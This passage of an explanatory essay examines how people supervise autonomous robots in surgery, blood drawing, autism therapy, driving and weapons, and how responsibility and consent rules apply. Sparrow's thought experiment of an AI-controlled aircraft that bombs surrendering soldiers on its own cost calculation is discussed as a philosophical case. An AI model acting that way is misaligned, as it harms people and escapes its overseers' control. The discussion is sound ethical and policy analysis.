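Some of the research published in 2026 still used only dead tissue or models. *ImitateCholec*, from January, is a public collection of more than 18,000 demonstrations from 34 gallbladder removals performed on pig tissue outside the body. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, from September, describes a robot that replaces a human surgeon's assistant. In tests on artificial organs, its tasks included lifting the liver so the surgeon could reach the gallbladder. The researchers compared the robot with human assistants who had different levels of experience.

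A surgeon with such an assistant has to supervise it while operating, and the flight-simulator experiments described earlier suggest that, with divided attention, the surgeon would catch a smaller share of its errors. The robot would also take over work that trainees now do to learn surgery. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review from January 2026, reports no clinical studies in its field that tested autonomous surgical AI on people.

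### What a supervising surgeon could still correct

If a surgical robot tears a blood vessel, the supervising surgeon can still limit the blood loss by taking control, gripping or pressing on the vessel, clearing the view with suction and closing the hole. If a small artery loses 50 millilitres a minute, it would take 15 minutes to lose 750 millilitres, about 15% of an adult's blood. A torn large vein losing a litre a minute would lose that much in 45 seconds.

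If a surgeon takes three seconds to start responding, about as long as drivers take on average, even the large vein loses only 50 millilitres before the response begins. The time needed to control the bleeding matters much more, and the surgeon may have to open the abdomen to do it. A surgeon in another city could recognise the bleeding but couldn't press on the vessel, so this kind of supervision requires someone in the operating room who can do the whole operation by hand.

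Three seconds is far too long when the cut is wrong, because scissors close in well under a second and the surgeon can't reverse the cut. According to The Robot Report, Kim's robot accepts spoken corrections, such as being told to move its left arm slightly to the left. This works while the robot is lining up a clip, but during a cut the blades would close before anyone finished the sentence.

In gallbladder surgery, the most feared error is cutting the common bile duct, the main channel from the liver to the gut, after mistaking it for the cystic duct. Repairing it usually takes another major operation. The robot places its clips before it cuts, which offers some protection because a surgeon can often remove a misplaced clip, though the clip may already have bruised the duct. The best time for supervision is therefore after the last clip, when the robot should stop and cut only if the surgeon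 agrees.

Suppose this pause costs $50 of operating-room time, an injured bile duct costs $500,000, and the surgeon catches one in five of the robot's clipping errors. Ignoring cases where the surgeon wrongly overrides the robot, the pause is worth its cost if the robot clips the wrong duct more than once in 2,000 operations. By most estimates, human surgeons injure the bile duct more often than that, so a robot that is only as safe as they are should have to pause.

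A catch rate of one in five may be realistic. Lawrence Way and colleagues analysed 252 bile duct injuries in 2003 and attributed 97% mainly to a visual illusion, in which the surgeon mistook the wrong duct for the right one. A supervisor who looks at the same image as the robot may make the same mistake. The pause would help more if the surgeon got new information during it, such as an X-ray of the ducts or a view with a dye that makes bile glow.

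### A robot that draws blood

Drawing blood is shorter and simpler than surgery, and a robot already draws blood from patients. Aletta, a machine from the Dutch company Vitestro, replaces a phlebotomist, a person trained to take blood, for most of the procedure. According to the FDA (2026), the patient positions an arm, and the patient or a supervisor presses a button. The machine searches for a vein with infrared light and ultrasound, then measures blood flow to check that the vessel isn't an artery. If no vein is suitable, it doesn't attempt the draw. Otherwise it tightens a tourniquet, cleans the skin, inserts the needle, changes the tubes, removes the needle and applies a bandage.

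The main published evidence is a trial called ADOPT, which took place in three Dutch outpatient departments in 2025. epocrates' *First autonomous blood draw robot authorized by FDA* (2026) summarises the results:

| Result | Figure |
|---|---|
| Patients screened | 1,743 |
| No suitable vein found | 110 (6%) |
| Patients the machine attempted | 1,633 |
| Success at the first attempt | 94.5% |
| Success, counting patients with no suitable vein | 88.5% |
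| Adverse events | 0.6% of draws, all mild |
| Median or typical time | About 2.5 minutes |

The most common adverse event was a vasovagal reaction, a drop in heart rate and blood pressure that can make a person faint. Some patients also had minor bruising (*Robotic Phlebotomy Rivals Human Care*, The Pathologist, 2026). The trial followed patients only passively for a week, according to its registry entry, *Autonomous Blood Drawing Optimization and Performance Testing*, so small bruises that appeared at home may have gone unreported.

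The robot's 94.5% success rate is within the published range for trained American phlebotomists, 93% to 97%. This comparison favours the robot, because it refused 110 of the 1,743 patients, the most difficult ones, and left them to people. Suppose a phlebotomist would succeed on the first attempt with 95% of all the patients but only 75% of those 110. The phlebotomist's success rate with the rest would then be about 96%, slightly better than the robot's. The trial had no comparison group treated by phlebotomists, so it can't show which is better.

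Vitestro paid for the trial, and some of its early figures were better than the final ones. Albert (2025) reported a 99% success rate among patients who said their veins were difficult, but the rate in the full results was 92.7%. That is still well above the 75% to 85% typical of manual draws in such patients, though the robot again selected which of them to attempt. *Intelligent blood collection robot*, a review, reports a similar overall rate for a different robot in Shanghai, 94.3% among 6,255 patients who had agreed to use it.

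A needle can occasionally injure a nerve, and the damage can last. If the true rate of serious harm were 1 in 545 draws, there would still be a 5% chance that a trial of this size had none. The absence of serious injuries in the trial therefore can't show that the machine causes them as rarely as a good phlebotomist does.

### One phlebotomist, three machines

MedTech Dive reports that Aletta received a CE mark in 2024, which allowed Vitestro to sell it in Europe. On 19 August 2026 the FDA authorised it for adults in outpatient clinics. A supervisor trained in phlebotomy must oversee it, and may oversee up to three machines at a time.

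This arrangement combines several forms of supervision. The phlebotomist starts each session, remains available if something goes wrong, and checks afterwards that the tubes are full. The machine handles the fastest danger itself: if the patient moves too much, the needle detaches and the draw stops without anyone across the room having to react. Other sensors can pause the procedure and alert the supervisor. The supervisor has more time to help when a patient faints, although a patient who slides off a chair can be hurt within seconds.

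Routine work may limit the number of machines per supervisor more than emergencies do. Suppose three machines each handle ten patients an hour. At the trial's rates, three or four of those patients would need someone to draw their blood by hand. Medical Device Network's *Vitestro's robotic blood drawing device meets trial endpoints* gives five minutes per patient for manual service, so these draws would take about 17 minutes. If loading the tubes, checking them and cleaning the machine take another minute per patient, the supervisor is busy for about 47 minutes of every hour. A fourth machine would raise this to about 63 minutes, unless another phlebotomist handled the manual draws.

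Emergencies would rarely overlap. At the same pace, three machines would together have an adverse event about once every five or six hours. If each event occupied the supervisor for five minutes, a second patient would need help during an event about once every 550 hours. Fainting at one machine doesn't usually cause fainting at the next, whereas the San Francisco blackout triggered help requests from hundreds of robotaxis at once.

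This calculation assumes that the supervisor catches every problem, but the authorisation notice doesn't state how often one person watching three machines does so. epocrates reports that the clinical data the FDA reviewed have not been published. Albert reported that a planned study at the Mayo Clinic would probably use one supervisor per machine, partly because staff would have to obtain each patient's consent. A study with that ratio would provide little evidence about how well one person can supervise three machines.

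One of the worst errors in drawing blood is putting one patient's label on another's tube, which can lead a doctor to treat the wrong disease or order the wrong blood for a transfusion. A person still labels the tubes and loads them into the machine, and someone responsible for three patients at once has more opportunities to mix them up. Vitestro plans to connect the machine to the laboratory's computer system, which would help confirm the patient's identity. Until then, a clinic could have the supervisor scan the patient's wristband and the tubes together just before pressing the button.

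### Therapy with a robot

DREAM, a European research project that began in 2014, used a small humanoid robot called NAO in therapy for autistic children. In many earlier studies, a hidden person had controlled the robot, so it did not replace a human. The DREAM researchers wanted NAO to choose its own actions while a therapist supervised, which they called supervised autonomy.

The robot led exercises in imitating movements, taking turns and joint attention, which means looking at the same thing as another person. In a typical exercise, NAO might look towards a picture and wait for the child to do the same. As Pablo Gómez Esteban and colleagues explained in 2017, software used cameras and other sensors to interpret the child's behaviour, then chose the robot's next action within the therapy script. The therapist could override the choice.

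The project's trial included a group of children who did the same kind of exercises with a therapist instead of the robot. Hoang-Long Cao and colleagues, who worked on the project, reported in 2019 that the results so far were equivalent to those of standard therapy. Erik Billing and colleagues (2020) published recordings of 61 children from the two groups, covering more than 3,000 sessions and 300 hours.

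"Equivalent" may be too strong a word for a trial of this size. With about 30 children in each group, even an observed difference of zero would be compatible with a true difference of up to about half a standard deviation in either direction, which could matter to a family. The trial also had no group with an unsupervised robot, so it can't show how much the therapist's supervision contributed.

If the robot does about as well as a therapist but still needs one therapist for each child, the clinic pays for a robot and saves no labour. To justify the expense, the clinic would need some other benefit, such as better attendance among children who enjoy the robot, or evidence that one therapist could safely supervise several children at once.

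Mark Coeckelbergh and colleagues (2016) surveyed parents, therapists and others about robots in autism therapy. Respondents generally approved of using them. The researchers concluded that it would be wise not to replace therapists and to develop robots with supervised autonomy, which they expected to create more trust. The survey was exploratory and measured people's expectations, so a clinic can learn from it that many families would object to an unsupervised robot, but not whether children would do worse with one.

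Most errors in these exercises do little immediate harm. If NAO praises a wrong response once, the therapist can correct it before the next exercise, since the recorded sessions averaged only about six minutes. If NAO did so for weeks, it might teach the child the wrong thing and use up therapy time the child needed. Distress is more urgent, and a therapist who knows the child may recognise it from a change in movement or voice well before the software does.

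### Why the supervision differs

| | Cutting a duct | Drawing blood | A therapy exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone undo the harm? | Often only with major surgery | Usually, but not a lasting nerve injury | Usually |
| Time to harm | Under a second | Under a second for a needle injury; longer for fainting | Minutes for distress; weeks for poor teaching |
| Can the robot stop midway? | Yes, until the blades close, but someone must finish the operation | Yes, by withdrawing the needle | Yes |
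| Can the patient object during the task? | No, if under general anaesthetic | Yes | Perhaps not in a way the robot understands |
| Supervision | A surgeon in the room, who approves each cut (proposed) | One phlebotomist for up to three machines | One therapist for each child |

Reversibility and speed explain why surgery needs the closest supervision. They also suggest that therapy should need less supervision than blood drawing, but in practice the phlebotomist may watch three patients while the therapist watches one. This is partly because DREAM was a research project, with less need to save labour. The machines also differ in how well they can detect their own errors. Aletta can detect whether blood is flowing and whether the arm has moved, which makes blood drawing close to what Li calls an entry-level task, one whose result the robot can measure itself. NAO has no comparably simple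 way to measure whether a child is frightened or learning.

An adult patient who is awake also helps supervise. A patient at the blood-drawing machine can report sharp pain or dizziness, or demand that the machine stop. A patient under general anaesthetic can't do any of this, and an autistic child may show distress in a way that only a parent or therapist understands. When patients can't report problems clearly, someone else has to watch them more closely.

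In the ADOPT trial, 18% of the patients surveyed would still have preferred a person next time. Luuk Giesen, Vitestro's chief medical officer and the designer of the trial, said in Clinical Chemistry Podcast's *Performance, safety, and patient experience of an autonomous robotic phlebotomy device* (2026) that patients should always have that choice. A clinic that already needs phlebotomists for patients whose blood the machine doesn't draw can easily offer it. A surgical patient's choice is harder to honour once the operation has begun. If the patient consented only to a robot supervised by a particular surgeon and that surgeon is called away, the team can't wake the patient to ask again.

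The ability to stop midway also helps to explain why robots mill bone in hospitals while soft-tissue robots are still being tested on dead pigs. A milling robot removes bone a little at a time while the surgeon watches the cutting tool and a monitor. The surgeon can't put the bone back, but may notice the cut drifting before it has gone far, stop the machine and finish by hand. When a robot takes hair follicles from an awake patient, the patient usually loses one follicle per error, and the clinician can stop between any two. Such a robot would be a better candidate than the bone mill for a trial in which one clinician supervises two machines.

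## Responsibility and consent as reasons for supervision

Suppose a blood-drawing machine became so reliable that the phlebotomist watching it never had an error to catch. Under the decision rule, the clinic should stop paying for that supervision. Many people would still object, because if the needle damaged a nerve one day, they would want somebody to answer for it. Their argument doesn't depend on preventing errors:

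1. When a task causes serious harm, someone must be answerable.
2. A robot can't be answerable.
3. A supervisor can be.

A task that could cause serious harm would therefore need a supervisor.

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow defends the first premise for warfare. He argues that respect for enemies requires someone to accept responsibility for killing them, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who decided and why. A patient's family surely has at least as strong a claim. Sparrow allows that some deaths are accidents for which nobody deserves blame, but he objects to using machines when it would typically be impossible to hold anyone responsible for the deaths they cause.

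The second premise holds for now. A robot has no money to pay compensation, and Sparrow doubts that anyone could punish it. Docking its wages or damaging its parts would count as punishment only if it suffered in a way people found morally serious. A machine that could suffer like that would have moral claims of its own, and an army would have as much reason to worry about losing it as about losing a soldier. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this doubt about punishing robots the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

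The third premise is much harder to defend. People can always blame a supervisor, but this is fair only if the supervisor had some control over what happened. The conclusion also follows only if nobody else could answer for the harm.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) defines a moral crumple zone as a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, and so protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

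One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water drain away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipes that started the trouble. The Los Angeles Times nonetheless reported "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". A presidential commission wrote that the accident would not have been major without human failures, although it also found problems throughout the plant's management and design.

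Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One pilot pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, causing a stall. The crew had about four minutes to recover, but the cockpit made recovery harder. The control sticks gave neither pilot any sense of what the other was doing. The nose was also so high that the computer rejected its readings and silenced the stall warning, which then came back whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Airbus already knew these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this aircraft, but American headlines concentrated on the pilots.

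Elish traces part of the problem to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so when the handover goes badly, the failure is officially the pilot's. Under a similar rule for robots, every missed takeover would count as the supervisor's fault.

Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave at least six massive overdoses. If a technician typed commands quickly in a certain wrong order, the machine delivered a dose but indicated that it hadn't, so the technician gave another. The press and the courts focused on the manufacturer. Elish suggests this was because the technicians could not see the fault and investigators had already found its cause by the time the public heard about it.

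Rafaela Vasquez, who was convicted over the Tempe crash, doesn't fit either pattern neatly. She and Uber share the blame, she for not watching the road and Uber for its weak oversight. Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault. The case resembles a moral crumple zone mainly because only she was held criminally responsible.

Elish picked these accidents to explain an idea, and mostly discusses American press coverage, so they aren't evidence of how often operators are blamed unfairly. But they show how a supervisor could make a robot more dangerous, because a company that can blame an employee for each accident has less reason to fix the machine.

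### What control has to include

Philosophers and diplomats who debate autonomous weapons often demand "meaningful human control", usually without explaining it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two conditions that a system has to meet, adapted from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will. Fischer and Ravizza hold that people are responsible for an action if it came from a process that responds to reasons and that they have accepted as their own. A severe phobia can stop someone from acting on good reasons, and a brainwashed person may respond to reasons that are someone else's.

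The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was actually detecting snow in the background. It would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. A taxi that stopped for school buses only because the surrounding traffic usually stopped would have the same flaw. If the other cars drove past the children, the taxi would too.

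Under the tracing condition, at least one person who designs, deploys or uses the system must understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a case where nobody meets this condition, because the programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts the responsibility but overestimates the weapon.

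This could easily happen in the parcel cell. The engineer might know the stop button makes the arm drop its box, but assume the supervisor will deal with emergencies. The supervisor might accept that duty even though nobody has explained what the button does.

People can also be responsible for harm they couldn't prevent at the time if their earlier decision led to it. Drunk drivers may be unable to control their cars, but they are responsible because they chose to drink before driving. Similarly, a surgeon who agrees to supervise six operations at once can't excuse a missed haemorrhage by saying they were in another room. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think operators have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make that check possible. If a manufacturer hides how its robot fails, responsibility shifts back to the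 manufacturer.

By this standard, having a person "in the loop" isn't enough, especially if they only press a button when a light comes on. The tracing condition could be satisfied by someone other than a supervisor, such as the engineer who decided how fast a taxi may drive past a school. So high-stakes robots need someone who understands them and accepts responsibility for them, but that person doesn't have to watch them work.

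The conditions are hard to inspect because the setting determines which reasons are relevant and how reliably a system must respond to them, so two inspectors could disagree about the same taxi. It is easier to test whether the person named as responsible understands the robot. An inspector could ask that person to predict what the robot will do in 20 situations, including some faults, and then run those situations in a simulator. Someone who gets half of them wrong doesn't understand the robot well enough to take responsibility for it.

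Meaningful control also doesn't make a robot safe or good. A commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, which is why the commander is guilty.

### Could the company answer instead?

What an injured person wants from whoever is answerable may include several things, and an individual supervisor can provide few of them.

| What the injured person may want | From a supervisor | From the maker or operating company |
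|---|---|---|
| An explanation | What they saw and did | The robot's records, software history and earlier incidents |
| Compensation | Rarely enough money | Money or insurance |
| Someone to blame | Fair if the supervisor had real control and misused it | Fair if the company was careless, though it may be hard to say who was |
| A change that prevents a repeat | Can stop one robot | Can correct or withdraw the whole fleet |

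The company is the better choice in most respects. It chose the robot, decided where to use it and set the number of supervisors, and it can pay for harm even when nobody was at fault. (The next section covers legal liability.) If the company has to pay, it also has a reason to prevent accidents in whatever way works best, which may mean hiring supervisors, slowing the robot down or buying a better sensor.

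A serious objection is that when hundreds of people have each contributed a little to a robot, it can be difficult to find anyone responsible for the result. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands, and Elish reports that she used the Therac-25 as an example. A company can also treat compensation as a business expense, settle in private and refuse to publish its records, so a bereaved family may get a cheque without ever meeting anyone who made a decision.

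The company could address this by naming a senior manager who must approve where and how the robots work, can withdraw them, and must publicly explain any serious accident. This manager would have far more control than someone who handles help requests from 40 cars. The parcel cell's shift manager already has part of this role. The manager must have real authority, though, or the company will only have shifted the blame from the operator to someone else with little control over the robots.

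A supervisor should still answer for their own conduct. A surgeon who approves a cut without looking at the screen has done something wrong, whatever the company did. But this is not a reason to add a supervisor to a robot that would otherwise work without one.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Sparrow's own conclusion is more troubling, because he argues that with some robots nobody could fairly answer. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. He considers three candidates for the blame:

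- **The programmers** may have warned the army that the machine could choose wrong targets. The more it learns from experience, the less they can predict or control it. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
- **The commanding officer** took a risk by sending the machine, as an officer does when firing long-range artillery. But a shell doesn't choose its target. If the machine really does, the officer is being punished for somebody else's choice.
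- **The machine** can't be punished, for the reasons given earlier.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them but not mature enough to bear responsibility for what they do. An army that uses such weapons must either hold no one responsible for some deaths or punish an officer unfairly, so he concludes that using them would be wrong.

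One reply is that even a clever machine is still a tool, and people are responsible for releasing it. An officer who deploys a weapon knowing it may attack prisoners is reckless, even if the officer couldn't have predicted which ones. Sparrow could respond that recklessness is a lesser wrong than murder, so part of the blame is still unassigned. That seems right, but the unassigned part may not matter so much. When a carefully designed bridge collapses in an unprecedented storm, the families are owed an explanation and compensation even though nobody deserves punishment.

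*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a later paper in the same journal, argues that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle and that the case against them rests on an incoherent assumption. Sparrow's argument does require an awkward sort of machine, one that decides enough to relieve people of responsibility but not enough to bear any itself. He admits that the boundaries of this category are fuzzy. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take the responsibility gap more seriously but think better design, training and rules can close it.

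Sparrow has also argued that autonomous weapons show disrespect for the enemy. *Robots and Respect* (2016) replies that they don't differ from widely accepted weapons in this way. A soldier killed by a mine or a missile launched from far away receives hardly any more personal consideration than one killed by an autonomous weapon.

This gives little reason to think that today's taxis and picking arms leave a responsibility gap. Sparrow himself treats existing autonomous weapons as similar to artillery, and a taxi company chooses its streets, software and speed limits much as a gunner chooses where to aim. His doubts about human oversight are more relevant. Even a person with the final say may rely on information that a machine has already interpreted. For example, a surgeon who approves a row of stitches relies on the software's map of the tissue. If the map is wrong in a way the surgeon couldn't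 see, the surgeon shouldn't take the blame for having approved the stitches.

### Weapons and "appropriate" human judgment

The demand for a responsible human is strongest for weapons, but even there the United States has not specified what the human must do. Its main policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

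The directive doesn't define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* cites a 2018 government paper that calls it a flexible term, because no single level of judgment suits every situation. The right level depends on factors such as the weapon's function, the time available and the ways the weapon might fail, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026). The original directive required a demanding senior review of proposed weapons, with some exemptions. It didn't ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out.

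The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* calls for controls that trained operators can readily understand, that show the system's status, and that include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. An official department summary adds that a weapon must have performed reliably under realistic conditions.

Defenders of the directive value its flexibility. A ship's defences may have seconds to stop a missile, while planners may have days to choose a building to attack, so a rule that suited one would be useless or dangerous for the other. But a rule does little to constrain an army that decides for itself what the rule requires, and Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the revised directive kept the ambiguous wording about human judgment without clarifying it.

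Just Security gives an example that supports the critics. A brigade sends drones to attack a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive. It isn't clear whether the drones may hunt for the tanks one by one, or whether the commander who approved the original attack would be responsible if they hit something else. A definition could settle this by stating how long an approval lasts and what change on the ground cancels it, without imposing the same level of control on every weapon. A surgeon's approval of a stitching plan needs the same kind of limit, since the tissue can move.

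In June 2026 a White House memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. That period ended in September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version. In its targeting doctrine, which it revised in April without an announcement, the Pentagon foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. In the terms used for other robots, supervision would move from a human starting each action to continuous monitoring. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Both forms of supervision could count as "appropriate", although a person who is only monitoring may have no time to prevent a wrong attack.

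### May someone insist on a human?

A person may refuse a robot and want a human instead for reasons unrelated to blame, even if good trials show that the robot draws blood, washes an older person or drives a taxi more safely than humans do.

The best case for respecting that refusal starts from the accepted medical principle that a competent adult may refuse treatment for any reason, even when refusing is dangerous, because it is their body. People also want more from care than safety. For an older woman who lives alone, the carer who washes her may be the only person she talks to that day, and a robot can't replace that conversation, however safely it washes her. She may also feel that being handled by a machine treats her as an object, and nobody else is in a better position to judge that. If her only alternative to the robot is no bath, her consent to it means little.

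However, a right to refuse a robot doesn't automatically include a right to somebody else's labour. If a care home has two carers at night and one spends an hour with a resident who rejects the robot, another resident may wait an hour in a wet bed. Dignity can also be a reason to use a robot. Some people would much rather have a robot help them on the toilet than a stranger, and would hate to have a supervisor watching through its cameras. A rule requiring a human for everyone would override these people's wishes, even if it was meant to respect them.

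Passengers have a weaker claim than patients because their choice endangers others. Suppose that human drivers seriously injure a bystander once in a million trips and robots once in two million. If passengers insisted on human drivers for ten million trips, about five more bystanders would be seriously injured, none of whom had any say. A passenger can reasonably refuse a driverless taxi and take a bus, but it is harder to see why the city should guarantee them a more dangerous driver.

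Arguments from responsibility and consent are mostly about who does the task, so a supervisor often wouldn't help. A patient who wants a phlebotomist to draw her blood won't be satisfied with one who only watches the robot do it. Consent is a better reason for a clinic to keep offering manual blood draws, as Vitestro's medical chief recommends, than to station someone beside every machine.

Supervision matters when people need to withdraw consent. An adult at a blood-drawing machine can say "stop" or press a button, but a person with dementia may agree to a bath and then resist by stiffening or turning away. If the robot can't reliably recognise this as a refusal, the care home needs a person who can, even if the robot never injures anyone.

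People also need to know what they are agreeing to. Before an operation, the surgeon should explain which parts the robot will perform by itself, who will supervise and from where, whether that person could finish the operation by hand, and what happens if they are called away. A patient who is asked only "Do you agree to robotic surgery?" learns none of this. Patients may still accept more risk with less supervision, but only for themselves, and their consent doesn't excuse the company for carelessness.

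### What people say they want

Surveys generally find strong support for having a human present. In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey of about 4,100 American adults, 87% favoured requiring every driverless vehicle to have a person in the driver's seat who could take over in an emergency, and 59% would not want a robot caregiver for themselves or a relative. The most common reason for rejecting the caregiver was the lack of human touch. In a European Commission survey the same year, only about a quarter of people in the EU said they would be comfortable with a robot operating on them.

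Nearly everyone who answered was imagining a robot they had not used. In the ADOPT trial, only 18% of the patients surveyed just after a robot drew their blood would have preferred a person next time. This is a good reason to ask people again after they have used a robot, but it doesn't prove that experience changes minds. People who dislike robots probably didn't join the trial, and a blood draw is much less frightening than an operation.

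The 87% also wanted an arrangement much like the one in Uber's test car in Tempe. Their answers show that people want somebody in charge, but not that this person could stop the car in time. A regulator would be reassuring people rather than protecting them if it required safety drivers because they are popular, without checking how many errors they catch.

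## What current laws and standards require

Several laws require a person to supervise certain robots, but none of the main ones appears to set a minimum share of errors the person must catch. We can compare the rules by what triggers the duty, who may supervise, how many robots each person may supervise, how fast supervisors must respond, and who is responsible for a failure.

| Rule | Trigger | Who may supervise | Robots per person | Response time | Who answers |
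|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | The system counts as high-risk | Someone with competence, training and authority | No number | None | Provider and user organisation, for breaches |
| EU Machinery Regulation (from January 2027) | A mobile machine works autonomously | No set qualification | No number | None | Manufacturer, for the design |
| Germany's 2021 act and 2022 ordinance | A car drives itself in an approved area | An engineer or technician with a driving licence | No number | "Without delay" for switching off | The car's keeper, even without fault |
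| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (full start planned for 2027) | Nobody in the car is in charge | A licensed operator's staff | Left to regulations | Left to regulations | Insurer first; companies for the driving |
| California vehicle-department rules (April 2026) | A car has no driver inside | Trained staff with a driving licence | The company decides and explains | 30 seconds for emergency officials | Manufacturer |
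| California SB 1246 (from July 2028) | The same | The same, but remote drivers must be in the US | Enough for the peak the company plans for | "Immediately"; 30 seconds for emergency officials | Manufacturer |
| Texas rules (2026) | A company runs driverless commercial vehicles | A support specialist | No number | None | Owner of the driving system, for traffic offences |
| US drone proposal, Part 108 (August 2025) | A drone flies beyond its operator's sight | A supervisor and flight coordinators | No single number | None | Operating company |
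| International code for autonomous ships (voluntary at first) | A cargo ship sails autonomously or by remote control | A master, who may be ashore | No number | None | Existing maritime law |
| ISO 10218 (2025, voluntary) | Someone builds or installs an industrial robot | Nobody required | None | None for people | Outside its scope |
| US authorisation of the Aletta blood-drawing machine (August 2026) | A clinic uses this machine | Someone trained in phlebotomy | Up to three | None in the notice | Ordinary liability law |

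Only the Aletta authorisation limits the number of machines per person. It covers one device that does one task, so choosing a limit was much easier than it would be for all cars on all streets.

### Which robots count as high-risk in Europe

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. A robot can be high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses such as hiring and biometric identification, but few robots perform them. Annex I lists product-safety laws. If one of those laws requires an outside body to check a product, AI software is high-risk when it is that product or performs a safety function in it.

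A surgical robot that plans its own stitches would almost certainly qualify, because European law requires outside checks of most medical devices that could injure a patient. The parcel arm's status depends on whether its software performs a safety function. Software that recognises people and stops the arm does, while software that only chooses grips for an arm behind a locked fence probably doesn't, even though it decides how the arm moves. The Digital Omnibus of 2026 amended the Act, so a manufacturer should check the current annex before relying on either answer.

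Article 14 does not apply directly to robotaxis. The Act leaves cars, aircraft and ships to their own approval laws, and lawmakers are supposed to take the Act's requirements into account when they add to those laws.

The Omnibus also postponed the duties. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products under Section A of Annex I. Some systems on the market by then will have a grace period.

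The European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text from July 2026, requires oversight "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice unexpected behaviour, interpret its output, overrule it, and stop it in a safe state. The parcel arm described earlier might not meet the last requirement, because its stop button makes it drop a smoking box among other parcels. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

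Article 14 of the EU AI Act also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, which few laws mention. But a company can put a warning in a manual without checking whether its supervisors still defer to the machine when it is wrong.

The article specifies how many people must check a system's output only for remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Law-enforcement and border agencies are exempt from this requirement if it is disproportionate under the law.

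Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires "effective" human oversight but gives no test of effectiveness. European standards bodies are writing technical standards for the Act and may provide one. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, describes possible checks, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. Uber's test car in Tempe had a trained driver and a camera, so it would have passed much of a checklist. An experiment that staged a hazard on a closed course after an hour of uneventful driving would have been more likely to expose the driver's inattention.

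### A supervisory function for mobile machines

The EU's Machinery Regulation is more specific about robots that move around, such as driverless forklifts. Where relevant, an autonomous mobile machine must have a supervisory function that lets a person remotely receive information from the machine and stop it, restart it or move it to a safe position. The regulation's corrected text sets 20 January 2027 as the start date.

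The supervisor may give no other commands this way. The permitted commands are available only if the supervisor can see the machine's surroundings, directly or indirectly, and the machine's protective devices are working. If the supervisory function is off, the machine must not be able to run. This last requirement is good because a lost connection then stops the forklift instead of leaving it unsupervised.

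The machine must also alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations that need intervention. A forklift can do this when a sensor fails or a pallet blocks its route. It can't alert the supervisor to a hazard it doesn't recognise, and the regulation doesn't require anyone to measure how often it misses one.

A picking arm may be required to have a supervisory function if it is mounted on a self-driving cart, but not if it is bolted to the floor. Mobility adds risk because the cart can meet people anywhere in the building, but a bolted arm beside a busy walkway may still be more dangerous than a mobile one in an empty aisle.

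### An engineer in Germany, immunity in Britain

Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving describes in unusual detail the job of the remote supervisor, whom it calls the technical supervisor. If a delivery van blocks a lane and the car can pass it only by crossing a solid line, the car must stop safely and may propose a manoeuvre to the supervisor, who assesses it and can approve it. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the car continuously, and the car must not carry out even an approved manoeuvre if it would endanger someone. Motional's system works in much the same way.

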